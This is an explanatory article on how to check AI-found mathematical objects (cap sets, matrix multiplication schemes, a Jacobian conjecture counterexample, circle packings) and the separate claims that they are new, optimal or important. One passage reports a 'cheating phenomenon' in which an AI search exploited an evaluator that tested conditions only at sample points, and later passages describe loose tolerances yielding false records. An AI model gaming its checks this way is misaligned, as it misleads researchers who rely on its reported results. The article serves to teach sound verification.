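# Checking an AI-found mathematical object and checking the claims that it is new, optimal or important

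## The separate claims inside an announced result

Since 2023, AI systems have found mathematical objects that people had looked for without success, such as larger sets of points with no three on a line, or ways to multiply matrices in fewer steps. Each is a construction, an object written out in full and offered as proof that something with a stated property exists. Constructions suit AI systems well because a short program can test them. For example, a program can check whether a list of 512 points has three on a line, so nobody needs to trust the machine that produced the list or understand how it did so.

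Announcements of AI-found mathematical objects usually include claims beyond the object's existence. For example, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), a white paper on a Google DeepMind coding agent, reports a procedure that multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications and calls it the "first improvement, after 56 years, over Strassen's algorithm in this setting".

A 4×4 matrix is a square array of 16 numbers. The schoolbook method for multiplying two of them uses four multiplications for each of the 16 entries in the product, or 64 in all. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that 2×2 matrices can be multiplied with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be split into four 2×2 blocks, so using his method on the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's procedure takes 48.

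### Taking the sentence apart

The sentence contains at least four claims: that the procedure works, that it answers the question people were asking, that it beats the record, and that nobody had it before. Readers tend to add two more, that nothing better exists and that the result matters. These claims differ in kind, so evidence for one can fail to support another.

That the procedure works is a claim of the form "this object has property P". Here the object is a rank decomposition. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* defines it as a list of triples (L, R, P), where L is a weighted sum of the entries of the first matrix A, R is a weighted sum of the entries of the second matrix B, and P is a 4×4 matrix of fixed coefficients. The list works if, for all A and B,

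A·B = L₁(A)·R₁(B)·P₁ + L₂(A)·R₂(B)·P₂ + … + L₄₈(A)·R₄₈(B)·P₄₈.

Each term uses one multiplication of the kind being counted, so 48 terms mean 48 multiplications. Matching coefficients on the two sides turns "for all A and B" into a finite list of equations that a computer can check.

Whether the procedure answers the question asked depends on the words "in this setting", which are easy to miss. In a footnote, Novikov and colleagues mention that algorithms with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed. Those algorithms fall outside the setting because they are not rank decompositions and cannot be applied recursively to larger matrices. An earlier 47-multiplication scheme also falls outside it because it works only in arithmetic modulo 2. For someone who wants the fewest multiplications for a single pair of 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers, with no recursion, 48 is not the best answer.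 Computation cannot check whether a formally defined property is the one the asker meant, because that depends on the asker's intention.

Checking that a result beats the record takes only simple arithmetic, such as confirming that 48 is less than 49. Finding the current record is harder. The claim is relative to a record in some table, catalogue or paper on a particular date, and it can soon be out of date. For example, Sun (2026), in *An Exact 56-Addition, Rank-23 Scheme for General 3×3 Matrix Multiplication*, improved on a recent run of schemes with 60, 59 and 58 additions.

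Calling a result "first" is a much larger claim than calling it "better than the table". It means that no earlier work contains the result, including papers in other fields, in other languages and under other names. No search can prove this, since a single overlooked paper would refute it. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, argue that beating the best known results on established problems is a clear sign that a discovery is new and did not come from the model's training data. This argument is reasonable for a problem that many specialists watch closely, since a better published answer would probably have reached the record of best known results. But such records can miss published work, as became plain in October 2025, when people announced AI solutions to problems of Paul Erdős that had already been solved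 in print. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), which reports AI-written proof attempts on questions drawn from research papers, cautions that a result's absence from the references its pipeline inspected is no evidence that the result is new.

Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), describes Strassen's algorithm as "previously known as the best in this setting", which is a claim about the record. It also reports that on more than 50 open problems the system rediscovered the state of the art in roughly 75% of cases, "to the best of our knowledge", and improved on it in 20%. The qualification appears beside the rediscovery figure, but it applies equally to the improvement figure, because both depend on knowing what the state of the art was.

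### Upper and lower bounds

The specimen sentence does not claim that 48 is the best possible, although people read it that way. A construction alone can never show this, because it does not rule out a better one.

Every such problem has a true best value, which is usually unknown. A construction bounds that value only from below if the goal is to make something large, and only from above if the goal is to make it small. For example, the kissing number is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, which shows that the maximum is at least 593, and Google DeepMind announced the result as a lower bound. In matrix multiplication, the goal is to use as few multiplications as possible, so a scheme with 48 multiplications gives an upper bound by showing that the minimum is at most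 48.

The claim that nothing better exists requires a bound in the other direction, which states that every object with property P, including those nobody has thought of, has a value no better than this one. A proof can establish this bound, and so can a bound certificate, which is data that a program can use to confirm that no object beats the stated value. Testing more objects cannot establish it unless the tests cover every possibility.

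In 1976, Julian Laderman found a scheme for multiplying 3×3 matrices with 23 multiplications. Nobody has found one with 22, but for a long time that showed only that searches had failed, not that 22 was impossible. Two lower bounds from October 2026, both in the references of *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026), narrowed the possibilities. In arithmetic modulo 2, the minimum is exactly 23. Over every field (a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide), the minimum is at least 21, so over the complex numbers it could still be 21, 22 or 23.

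It is also unknown whether 48 multiplications is the minimum for 4×4 matrices over the complex numbers, and Epoch AI poses the search for a scheme with 47 or fewer as a problem for AI systems. Finding one would break the record of 48 but would not affect the claim that the 48-multiplication scheme was the first improvement on Strassen. Sun presents the 56-addition scheme as an improvement and explicitly makes no claim that 56 is globally optimal.

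Whether the result matters is a judgement that depends on who is judging. The phrase "after 56 years" suggests that it does, but the time between two dates doesn't measure how many people tried or what depends on the answer. The reduction from Strassen's 49 multiplications to 48 has some theoretical interest because the method can be applied recursively to larger matrices. The work of multiplying two n×n matrices then grows roughly as n to the power 2.792, instead of 2.807. But *OpenAI Math* (2026), a listing of results from an unreleased OpenAI model, includes a bound of 9/4 on that exponent, so a theorist who ranks methods by exponent alone has little use for either method. A programmer would ask about the additions, the memory and the complex arithmetic.

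### How the objects are found

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, shows the method in its simplest form. One of its targets was the cap set problem. The goal is to choose as many points as possible from those with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, so that no three chosen points lie on a line in arithmetic modulo 3. The maximum is 4 of the 9 points in two dimensions, but it is unknown in eight dimensions, where there are 6,561 points.

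Romera-Paredes and colleagues first wrote an evaluator, a program of a few lines that tests and scores each candidate. It takes a set of points, returns the set's size if it is a cap set, and returns nothing otherwise. They also wrote a skeleton, a greedy procedure that sorts all the points by priority and goes down the list, adding every point that does not complete a line. The only part left to find was the function that assigns the priorities, which initially gave every point a zero.

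In each round of the loop, a language model receives two earlier versions of the priority function, sorted by score, and writes a new one. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function and scores the resulting set. The system discards programs that crash, run out of time or produce invalid sets. It stores the rest in a database and draws the next examples from there, favoring high scores. To keep the search from settling on one idea too early, the database holds several separate populations. The system periodically wipes the worse half of them and restarts each from a good program in a surviving population. After about a million samples from the model, Romera-Paredes and colleagues had a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous best had 496.

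AlphaEvolve works the same way on a larger scale. It rewrites whole files of code, its evaluators can run for hours, and it needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. Often the program it evolves searches for the object instead of building it directly. The search starts from the best construction so far and has a fixed time limit, and the program's score is the score of the best object it finds. For matrix multiplication, the score was based on the lowest number of multiplications the program reached and how often it reached that number from different random starts. The evaluator rounded each scheme's entries to whole or half numbers so that only exactly correct schemes counted.

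In both systems, the evaluator returns a score. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes the whole process as a search for the program p that maximises V(p), where V is the evaluator's score. That formula does not cover most of the six claims. The cap set evaluator returns 512 whether the record is 496 or 600. It has no access to the literature and no measure of what mathematicians care about. People make those comparisons afterwards or build extra tools for them. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a loop reduced to a single Python script, which still needs a component to download the current records from Packomania, a website that collects the best known packings. Comparing a packing with those records shows whether it beats them, but not whether it has already appeared in a journal.

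Even the claim that the object works depends on V measuring the right thing. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and encountered what they call a "cheating phenomenon". When an evaluator tested a condition such as positivity only at sample points, the search could find objects that met the condition at those points but violated it between them. On some problems, AlphaEvolve never reached the best construction in the literature, so a search that stops improving is weak evidence that nothing better exists.

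Each announced result combines claims that a quick exact test can settle with claims that need human judgement. Such a test can check the 48-multiplication scheme, but people still have to judge whether it was new and whether it matters. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, wrongly separates cases where such a test exists, in which it concludes that the verification gap "nearly vanishes", from other cases, in which it leaves novelty and significance to human judgement.

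### Checking a proof

Some claims about objects cannot be settled by any finite test and need a proof. In work by Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve found a recipe for Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side. For every prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, the recipe gives a set of at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. For p = 5, that is 53 points out of 125, and a program can check the set directly. It can also check p = 13 and p = 17, but it cannot check every case because there are infinitely many such primes. The researchers therefore had one AI system, Deep Think, write a proof for all of them and another, AlphaProof, translate it into Lean.

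Lean is a proof checker, software that confirms each step of a proof written in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step against the rules of logic and the axioms and theorems already in place. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that the kernel rejects an invalid proof wherever it came from, so the tools around it can be complex and even buggy. Checking an object means computing whether that one object has the property, whereas checking a proof means confirming that a statement follows from the axioms, even if the statement is about infinitely many things. A proof checker can therefore confirm "nothing better exists" once somebody has found the proof. Prose proofs are more prone to error. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) records that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October 2026 after a shared sign error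 broke a construction they relied on.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement is the one people had in mind. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) warns that a correct and verified proof can be mathematically meaningless if a definition is wrong. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* also distinguishes checking a proof from checking that its statement is the intended one, and it treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs like deliberately deceptive ones when checking them. It recommends using several independently written kernels to compare such proofs with a statement that a trusted person wrote beforehand. This guards against accepting a proof of a different theorem, but it does not check whether the theorem is new or important.

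### What would settle each claim

| Claim | Its form | What would settle it | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object works | This object has property P | An exact check of the object itself | Anyone with the object and a computer |
| It answers the question asked | P is the property the asker meant | Reading P against the original source of the question, and asking its author where possible | People who know the problem |
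| It beats the record | Its value is better than the best entry in a given record on a given date | An up-to-date record for the same setting | Anyone, once a specialist has pointed to the right record |
| Nobody had it before | No earlier work contains it | One earlier source refutes it; a wide search only makes it more likely | Specialists, with search tools |
| Nothing better exists | Every object with property P is no better than this one | A matching bound, with a proof or a bound certificate | Whoever can find the proof; a program can then check a formal proof or a certificate |
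| It matters | A judgement | No test; reasons, and later use by other people | Mathematicians in the area, and users |

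## Checking a finite object exactly

Checking that an announced object has its stated property takes four steps.

1. Get the object itself as raw data, such as a list of points, a table of coefficients or a set of polynomials. A picture or a score is not enough.
2. Write a test from the mathematical definition, without reusing the finders' own test.
3. Run the test in exact arithmetic, that is, with integers, fractions or symbols and no rounding.
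4. Confirm the size or count in the announcement, because an object can have the property and still be smaller than announced.

Exact arithmetic matters because computers normally store a number like 0.1 as a nearby binary fraction, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly different from 0.3. Anyone who writes a test with such numbers has to decide how much error to allow, whereas integers and fractions can be compared exactly. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) treats the two situations differently in a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems. When a problem asks for an object with certain properties, a program checks every one of them. When it asks for a formula for some constant, the program compares the formula's value with a reference value to up to 20 digits. The paper treats a formula that passes as a high-confidence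 conjecture until someone proves it.

### Cap sets

A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line, where coordinates are added modulo 3, so 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. Three distinct points lie on a line exactly when they sum to zero modulo 3 in every coordinate. The line through two distinct points a and b, with d = b − a, goes through a, a + d = b and a + 2d, then returns to a because 3d = 0. Every line therefore has exactly three points, and they sum to 3a + 3d = 0. Conversely, if three distinct points a, b and c sum to zero, then c = −(a + b), which equals a + 2d modulo 3, so c is on the line through a and b.

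So a test only has to go through pairs. For any two points a and b, only the point −(a + b) would complete the line, and the test checks whether that point is in the set. Here is the whole check for the four points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1).

| Pair | Point that completes the line | In the set? |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (0,1) | (0,2) | No |
| (0,0), (1,0) | (2,0) | No |
| (0,0), (1,1) | (2,2) | No |
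| (0,1), (1,0) | (2,2) | No |
| (0,1), (1,1) | (2,1) | No |
| (1,0), (1,1) | (1,2) | No |

The four points form a cap set. Adding (2,2) would produce a set that is not a cap set, since (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) sum to (3,3), which is (0,0) modulo 3.

Every point in the middle column contains a 2 because two different points made of 0s and 1s differ in some coordinate, and the third point must have a 2 there. The same argument works in any dimension, so in eight dimensions we get a cap set without any search by taking all 2⁸ = 256 points made of 0s and 1s. FunSearch's set has 512 points, compared with the earlier record of 496. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains that this improvement rests on one specific set, and that a finite computation can decide whether it is a cap set.

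A set of 512 points has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs. If the file has one point per line, with spaces between the coordinates, this Python program does the check:

```python
points = [tuple(map(int, line.split())) for line in open("points.txt")]
S = set(points)
assert len(points) == len(S) == 512
assert all(len(p) == 8 and set(p) <= {0, 1, 2} for p in S)
for i, a in enumerate(points):
    for b in points[i+1:]:
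        c = tuple(-(x + y) % 3 for x, y in zip(a, b))
        assert c not in S
```

The two assertions before the loop confirm that there are 512 different points and that each has eight coordinates, all 0, 1 or 2. The loop computes the third point for each pair and looks it up. The program stops with an error at the first failure, and it takes about a second to run on a laptop.

Finding the set was much harder than checking it. *X-evolve* (2025), which describes a later search system that also reached 512, reports that there are about 10⁷⁷⁹ ways to choose 512 points in eight dimensions. Only 4 of Romera-Paredes and colleagues' 140 runs in eight dimensions reached 512. The check would be the same if someone had guessed the points.

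Romera-Paredes and colleagues published the evolved program that generates the set, along with a simpler explicit construction they worked out by reading the program. A tester can produce the list of points either way, and both lists should pass. *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (2026) describes a larger cap set, in nine dimensions, made of three parallel layers with 512, 80 and 512 points. Each outer layer is FunSearch's set after a linear change of coordinates. The paper's repository contains the full point lists and exact checks of both the cap property and that equivalence. Checking all 608,856 pairs of the 1,104 points still takes only a few seconds.

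One finite object can support a claim about infinitely many cases. FunSearch also improved the lower bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow with the dimension, by finding an admissible set. This is a list of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 that describes how to combine small cap sets into large ones. All the vectors have the same number of non-zero entries, but no two have them in exactly the same positions. Any three vectors have a coordinate where their entries are (0, 1, 2), (0, 0, 1) or (0, 0, 2), in some order.

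One of FunSearch's admissible sets has 3,003 vectors of length 15. A direct test checks about 4.5 billion triples, which is slow in Python but feasible in a faster language. This test confirms only that the set is admissible. The bound on cap sets also depends on a theorem that turns an admissible set into cap sets in higher and higher dimensions, so a tester has to trust or check its proof too. Another of the admissible sets has 237,984 vectors and more than 2 × 10¹⁵ triples. A tester would need a shortcut, such as using the set's symmetry, and would then have to check that the shortcut is valid.

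### Matrix multiplication

For matrix multiplication, the object is a rank decomposition, a list of terms that each use one multiplication. Strassen's has seven. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write them as follows, with a for entries of the first matrix and b for entries of the second:

- M₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
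- M₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- M₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- M₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)
- M₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- M₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- M₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

Additions and subtractions then give the four entries of the answer:

- c₁₁ = M₅ + M₄ − M₂ + M₆
- c₁₂ = M₂ + M₁
- c₂₁ = M₆ + M₃
- c₂₂ = M₅ + M₇ + M₁ − M₃

The correct value of c₁₁ is a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. When someone multiplies out the brackets, the product a₁₂b₂₁ must therefore appear in c₁₁ exactly once, and a product like a₂₂b₂₂ must cancel completely. There is one such requirement for each choice of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of the answer. Together they are the Brent equations. Write Lᵣ[i,j] for the coefficient of aᵢⱼ in the left factor of term r, Rᵣ[k,l] for the coefficient of bₖₗ in the right factor, and Pᵣ[m,n] for the coefficient with which term r enters cₘₙ. Then for all i, j, k, l, m and n,

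Σᵣ Lᵣ[i,j] · Rᵣ[k,l] · Pᵣ[m,n] = 1 if i = m, j = k and l = n, and 0 otherwise.

For 2×2 matrices there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equations. The table shows the calculation for the equation for a₂₂b₂₂ in c₁₁, where the sum should be 0.

| Term | Coefficient of a₂₂ | Coefficient of b₂₂ | Coefficient in c₁₁ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| M₂ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| M₃ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
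| M₄ | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| M₅ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M₆ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| M₇ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | 0 |

The equation holds because M₄ and M₅ cancel. If someone miscopied M₄ with a₁₂ + a₂₂ as its first factor, the sum would be 2 and the test would fail.

For 4×4 matrices, each matrix has 16 entries, so there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations. The right-hand side is 1 in 64 of them and 0 in the rest. AlphaEvolve's scheme has 48 terms, each with 48 coefficients, for a total of 2,304 numbers. The test computes 4,096 × 48 = 196,608 products of three coefficients and adds them up in groups of 48, which takes a computer a few seconds at most. If all 4,096 equations hold, the scheme multiplies any two 4×4 matrices correctly. The equations don't rely on ab equalling ba, so the scheme also works when the entries are themselves matrices, which allows it to be used recursively. Multiplying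 a few random matrices is a quick test that would catch most copying errors, but it checks the scheme only on those matrices.

The equations prove the scheme correct only if its coefficients are exact. The search behind this scheme adjusts all the coefficients a little at a time to shrink the total error, and it ends with numbers like 0.4998. Those coefficients multiply matrices almost correctly, but that doesn't prove that an exact scheme exists nearby. For some matrix sizes, approximate schemes can get as close as one likes with fewer terms than any exact scheme. AlphaEvolve's evaluator therefore rounded every coefficient to an integer or half-integer before testing. Rounding can ruin a promising candidate, but it cannot make a wrong scheme pass. Novikov and colleagues also asked for near-integer solutions in the prompt, and AlphaEvolve itself added a penalty to the search program for coefficients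 far from integers and half-integers.

Half-integer coefficients are also easy to test. Doubling every coefficient makes them all whole numbers and changes the right-hand sides of the equations from 1 and 0 to 8 and 0, so the whole check can use integers.

AlphaEvolve's scheme uses complex numbers, which contain i, the square root of −1. This doesn't require rounding either. A program can store p + qi as the pair (p, q) and multiply by the rule

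(p + qi)(r + si) = (pr − qs) + (ps + qr)i,

which needs only addition, subtraction and multiplication of ordinary fractions. For example, (½ + ½i)² is exactly ½i. Each Brent equation then has two parts. The real part of the sum must be 1 or 0 as before, and the imaginary part must be 0.

Dumas and colleagues also found a version of the 48-term 4×4 scheme that has only rational coefficients, so a tester can check it with ordinary fractions instead of complex arithmetic. They found it through a change of coordinates, since certain changes turn one correct scheme into another with the same number of terms. To illustrate this, they put i into Strassen's scheme, which doesn't need it, and the scheme still works because factors such as −i and i multiply to 1. Novikov and colleagues posted their original coefficients in an online notebook, and the catalogue entry *Description of fast matrix multiplication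 algorithm* includes a version without complex coefficients as text files.

### The Jacobian counterexample

A cap set or a multiplication scheme can improve a bound. A single object can also refute a conjecture about infinitely many cases, as happened in July 2026 with a conjecture from 1939.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps. In three dimensions, such a map sends a point (x, y, z) to a point whose coordinates f₁, f₂ and f₃ are polynomials in x, y and z. Its nine partial derivatives, each measuring how fast one output changes with one input, form a 3×3 matrix. Where the determinant of this matrix is not zero, the map is locally invertible, so points close together have different images. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map has a polynomial inverse.

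On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample on X that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The headline of Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* quotes the post. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, gives the map in full:

- f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
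- f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Two computations confirm the counterexample. One shows that different points have the same image, so the map has no inverse of any kind. The other shows that the determinant is a non-zero constant, so the conjecture applies to this map.

The points are (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), and all three go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the first, nearly every term vanishes. For the second, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and

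- f₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- f₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The third point is the second with the signs of x and y reversed. This leaves f₁ unchanged and reverses the signs of f₂ and f₃, which are zero anyway. Two points would have been enough.

A tester can also look for other points that share an image instead of relying on the announced ones. Gao's formulas for such points give (0, 0, −1), (1/2, −3, 26) and (−1/2, 3, 26), which all map to (−1, 0, 0).

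For the determinant, a computer algebra system takes the nine derivatives, multiplies everything out and gets −2. Every other term cancels, which is surprising. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog What's new, notes that the determinant of a map of degree seven could have degree 18 and counts 1,299 coefficients that would have to vanish. The binomial formula in the post gives 1,329, but the error doesn't affect the argument.

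The cancellation can also be followed by hand, using two substitutions from Gao's account. Let u = 1 + xy and g = 2 − 3xy − x²z. Where x is not zero, the map becomes

f₁ = (u + u² − gu³)/x², f₂ = (2 + 4u − 3gu²)/x, f₃ = gx.

This splits the map into two steps, from (x, y, z) to (x, u, g) and from there to (f₁, f₂, f₃), and by the chain rule their determinants multiply. The determinant of the first step is −x³, because u changes with y at rate x and g changes with z at rate −x². Expanding the determinant of the second step along the row for f₃ gives two parts:

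(−3gu² − 2gu³ + 3g²u⁴)/x³ and (2 + 3gu² + 2gu³ − 3g²u⁴)/x³.

They add up to 2/x³, so the determinant of the whole map is −x³ · 2/x³ = −2 wherever x is not zero. The determinant is a polynomial, so it must also be −2 where x is zero.

Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that other people had confirmed the result within hours, by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a short check in Mathematica, a computer algebra system. Confirming the result did not require knowing why the map works. Explanations followed within days. Tao's post on What's new, dated 21 July, builds the map from multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, and on 23 July David Speyer described it in terms of the tangent lines of a curve.

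Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the counterexample in Isabelle, a proof checker like Lean. They proved that the determinant is −2 and that the three points have the same image. They also proved that the three points are distinct and that the program's rules for differentiating polynomials give the true derivatives, two facts usually taken for granted in a quick check. The counterexample extends to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

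### How a check can go wrong

Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors, but a check can still give the wrong answer if the test or the data is faulty.

If the same AI system wrote the object and the test, both may share its misunderstanding of the problem, and a wrong object will pass. The error shows up only when somebody else writes a second test from the definition and the two disagree. It also helps to run any test first on objects whose status is certain. A cap set test, for example, should accept the four points above and reject them once (2,2) is added. A faulty test can also reject a good object, and careful people make these mistakes too. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's benchmark of open problems lost two problems in July 2026 because their checking programs "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity".

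Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark asks AI systems for formal proofs. The system works in one isolated environment, and the checker runs in another with its own clean copy of the software and the problem statement. Only the text of the proof passes between them, so nothing the system changes in its environment can affect the verdict. The same precaution works for finite objects if the tester accepts only data. A list of 512 points cannot alter the test, even if the list is wrong, but a program that prints "valid, 512 points" does not show that a valid list exists.

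**A point appears twice.** If two of a file's 512 lines are the same point a, the program above finds only 511 different points and the first assertion fails. Without that assertion, the loop would still stop, because −(a + a) is a modulo 3, and it would report a line consisting of one point three times. But if someone treats this as a bug and changes the loop to skip equal points while still counting the lines of the file, a set of 511 passes as 512. With 16 such repeats, FunSearch's set would only have matched the earlier record of 496.

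A program can also miss a repeated point when its coordinates are written differently. Modulo 3, the points (0,3) and (0,0) are the same, but a program that compares them as written treats them as different, so the second assertion requires every coordinate to be 0, 1 or 2. In the Jacobian example, writing one point in two ways, say with 13/2 and 26/4, would produce a false collision. Putting all fractions in lowest terms before comparing prevents this.

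**The test uses the wrong definition.** A program might check a proposed cap set for ordinary straight lines instead of lines modulo 3. It would then miss the points (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0), which are not on an ordinary straight line but are on a line modulo 3, because they sum to (3,3). Running the test on small cases with known answers reveals the mistake. In two dimensions there are nine points, so a program can try all 2⁹ subsets. The largest subset that passes has four points under the right definition and six under the ordinary one. Testing in the wrong arithmetic causes a similar error. Strassen's scheme with every minus sign changed to a plus satisfies all 64 Brent equations modulo 2, where 1 and −1 are the same, but it fails for ordinary numbers.

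A wrong definition can also make a correct object fail. Files often store the third matrix of each term as its transpose, with rows and columns swapped. Dumas and colleagues write Strassen's scheme both this way and in the form above. A tester who misses the swap ends up testing a scheme for the transpose of AB. If the scheme is correct, exactly 8 of the 64 equations then fail for 2×2 matrices, and 96 of the 4,096 for 4×4 matrices. Half of the failing sums are 0 where they should be 1, and the other half are 1 where they should be 0. A copying error rarely leaves such a regular pattern, so it helps to check which equations fail before declaring the scheme wrong.

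**The data file is missing.** This failure is the easiest to notice because there is nothing to test. The announcement may give only a size and a picture, or a link that no longer works. A program that generates the object is an acceptable substitute if it gives the same output every time, since the tester can run it once, save the output and test that. The search program is a much poorer substitute. FunSearch's eight-dimensional search succeeded in 4 of 140 runs, so someone repeating it would need about 35 full runs on average to get one set of 512 points, and a failed run would not show that the original claim was false. Until somebody supplies the object, readers have to trust the people who announced it that it works.

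## Checking packings and other objects given in decimals

A program can test a cap set or a multiplication scheme without rounding, but packings are harder to check. The best positions for circles in a square usually involve square roots and other numbers whose decimals never end, and a numerical search typically keeps only about 16 digits of each. The search also pushes circles together until they touch, so rounding leaves some touching pairs slightly apart and makes others overlap slightly. The resulting decimals are good evidence that a packing exists, but they are not yet a proof.

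Rounding can make a valid packing invalid, as two circles in a unit square show. The sum of their radii is largest, without overlapping, when they sit in opposite corners and touch. If they are equal, each has radius 1 − √2/2 = 0.292893…, and the sum is 2 − √2 = 0.585786…. Rounding to four decimals gives a radius of 0.2929 and centres at (0.2929, 0.2929) and (0.7071, 0.7071). The squared distance between the centres is then 2 × 0.4142² = 0.34312328, which is less than the square of the sum of the radii, 0.5858² = 0.34316164. The circles therefore overlap by about 0.00003, and the sum of their radii exceeds the true maximum.

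A test that ignores overlaps below 0.0001 would accept this impossible packing. Numerical evaluators often need such an allowance, called a tolerance, to avoid rejecting good packings because of rounding errors. To turn the decimals into a proof, a tester can replace them with fractions, shrink the circles by a safety margin, use interval arithmetic, or find an equivalent object with integer coordinates.

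### Twenty-six circles in a square

One of AlphaEvolve's records is for packing circles of any sizes into a square of side length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Novikov and colleagues report an improvement from 2.6340 to 2.6358 in an overview figure that does not state the number of circles. Their appendix lists an improvement from 2.634 to 2.635 for 26 circles, so the figure refers to that case. The similar number 2.3658 is for 21 circles in a rectangle.

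The first fix is to read each decimal as an exact fraction, so that 0.2929 becomes 2929/10000. The list then describes exact circles. A circle with centre (x, y) and radius r is inside the square if x and y are both between r and 1 − r. Two circles do not overlap if the squared distance between their centres is at least the square of the sum of their radii. Comparing squared distances avoids square roots, which cannot always be written as fractions. For 26 circles, there are 104 conditions for the sides of the square and 325 for the pairs of circles.

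An unmodified list will probably fail, because some of the touching circles overlap. The second repair is to shrink every radius by a small margin and leave the centres where they are. A margin of one billionth is enough if no two circles overlap by more than two billionths and no circle crosses a side by more than one billionth. This program applies both repairs to a file with x, y and r on each line:

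```python
from fractions import Fraction as F
margin = F(1, 10**9)
rows = [tuple(map(F, line.split())) for line in open("circles.txt")]
C = [(x, y, r - margin) for x, y, r in rows]
assert len(C) == 26
for i, (x, y, r) in enumerate(C):
    assert 0 < r <= x <= 1 - r and r <= y <= 1 - r
    for u, v, s in C[i+1:]:
        assert (x - u)**2 + (y - v)**2 >= (r + s)**2
assert sum(r for x, y, r in C) > F("2.635")
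```

If the program finishes without an error, the shrunken circles are a valid packing, even if the original circles overlapped. Shrinking 26 radii by a billionth each lowers their sum by 0.000000026, while the gain over the old record is 0.0018, about 70,000 times as much. The last line of the program uses 2.635 because the appendix gives the old record to only three decimals, so it may have been slightly higher than 2.6340. Even if it was just under 2.635, the gain is still 0.0008.

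A loose tolerance can create a false record. If an evaluator lets circles overlap each other or the sides by up to t, a search can add t/2 to every radius of a valid packing and still pass the check. With 26 circles, this raises the sum of the radii by 13t. A tolerance of 0.0001 would therefore allow a false gain of 0.0013, which is comparable to the real gain.

The gain is large enough that it would remain if every number were given to only five decimals. Rounding a centre to five decimals moves it by at most 0.0000071. Reducing each radius by that amount and then rounding it down lowers each radius by at most 0.0000171 and the sum of the radii by at most 0.00044. Georgiev and colleagues report that the white paper gave truncated values for its packing, which were enough to improve the third decimal. Others later improved the record in further decimals.

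Some packing problems fix the size of the pieces. For example, AlphaEvolve packed 11 hexagons with sides of length 1 into a larger hexagon with sides of length 3.931, where the previous best was 3.943. A tester can still shrink every piece about its own centre, then enlarge the whole packing until the pieces are back to full size. If the pieces shrink by one part in a billion, the enlargement adds only about 0.000000004 to each side of the outer hexagon.

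### A gain of three millionths

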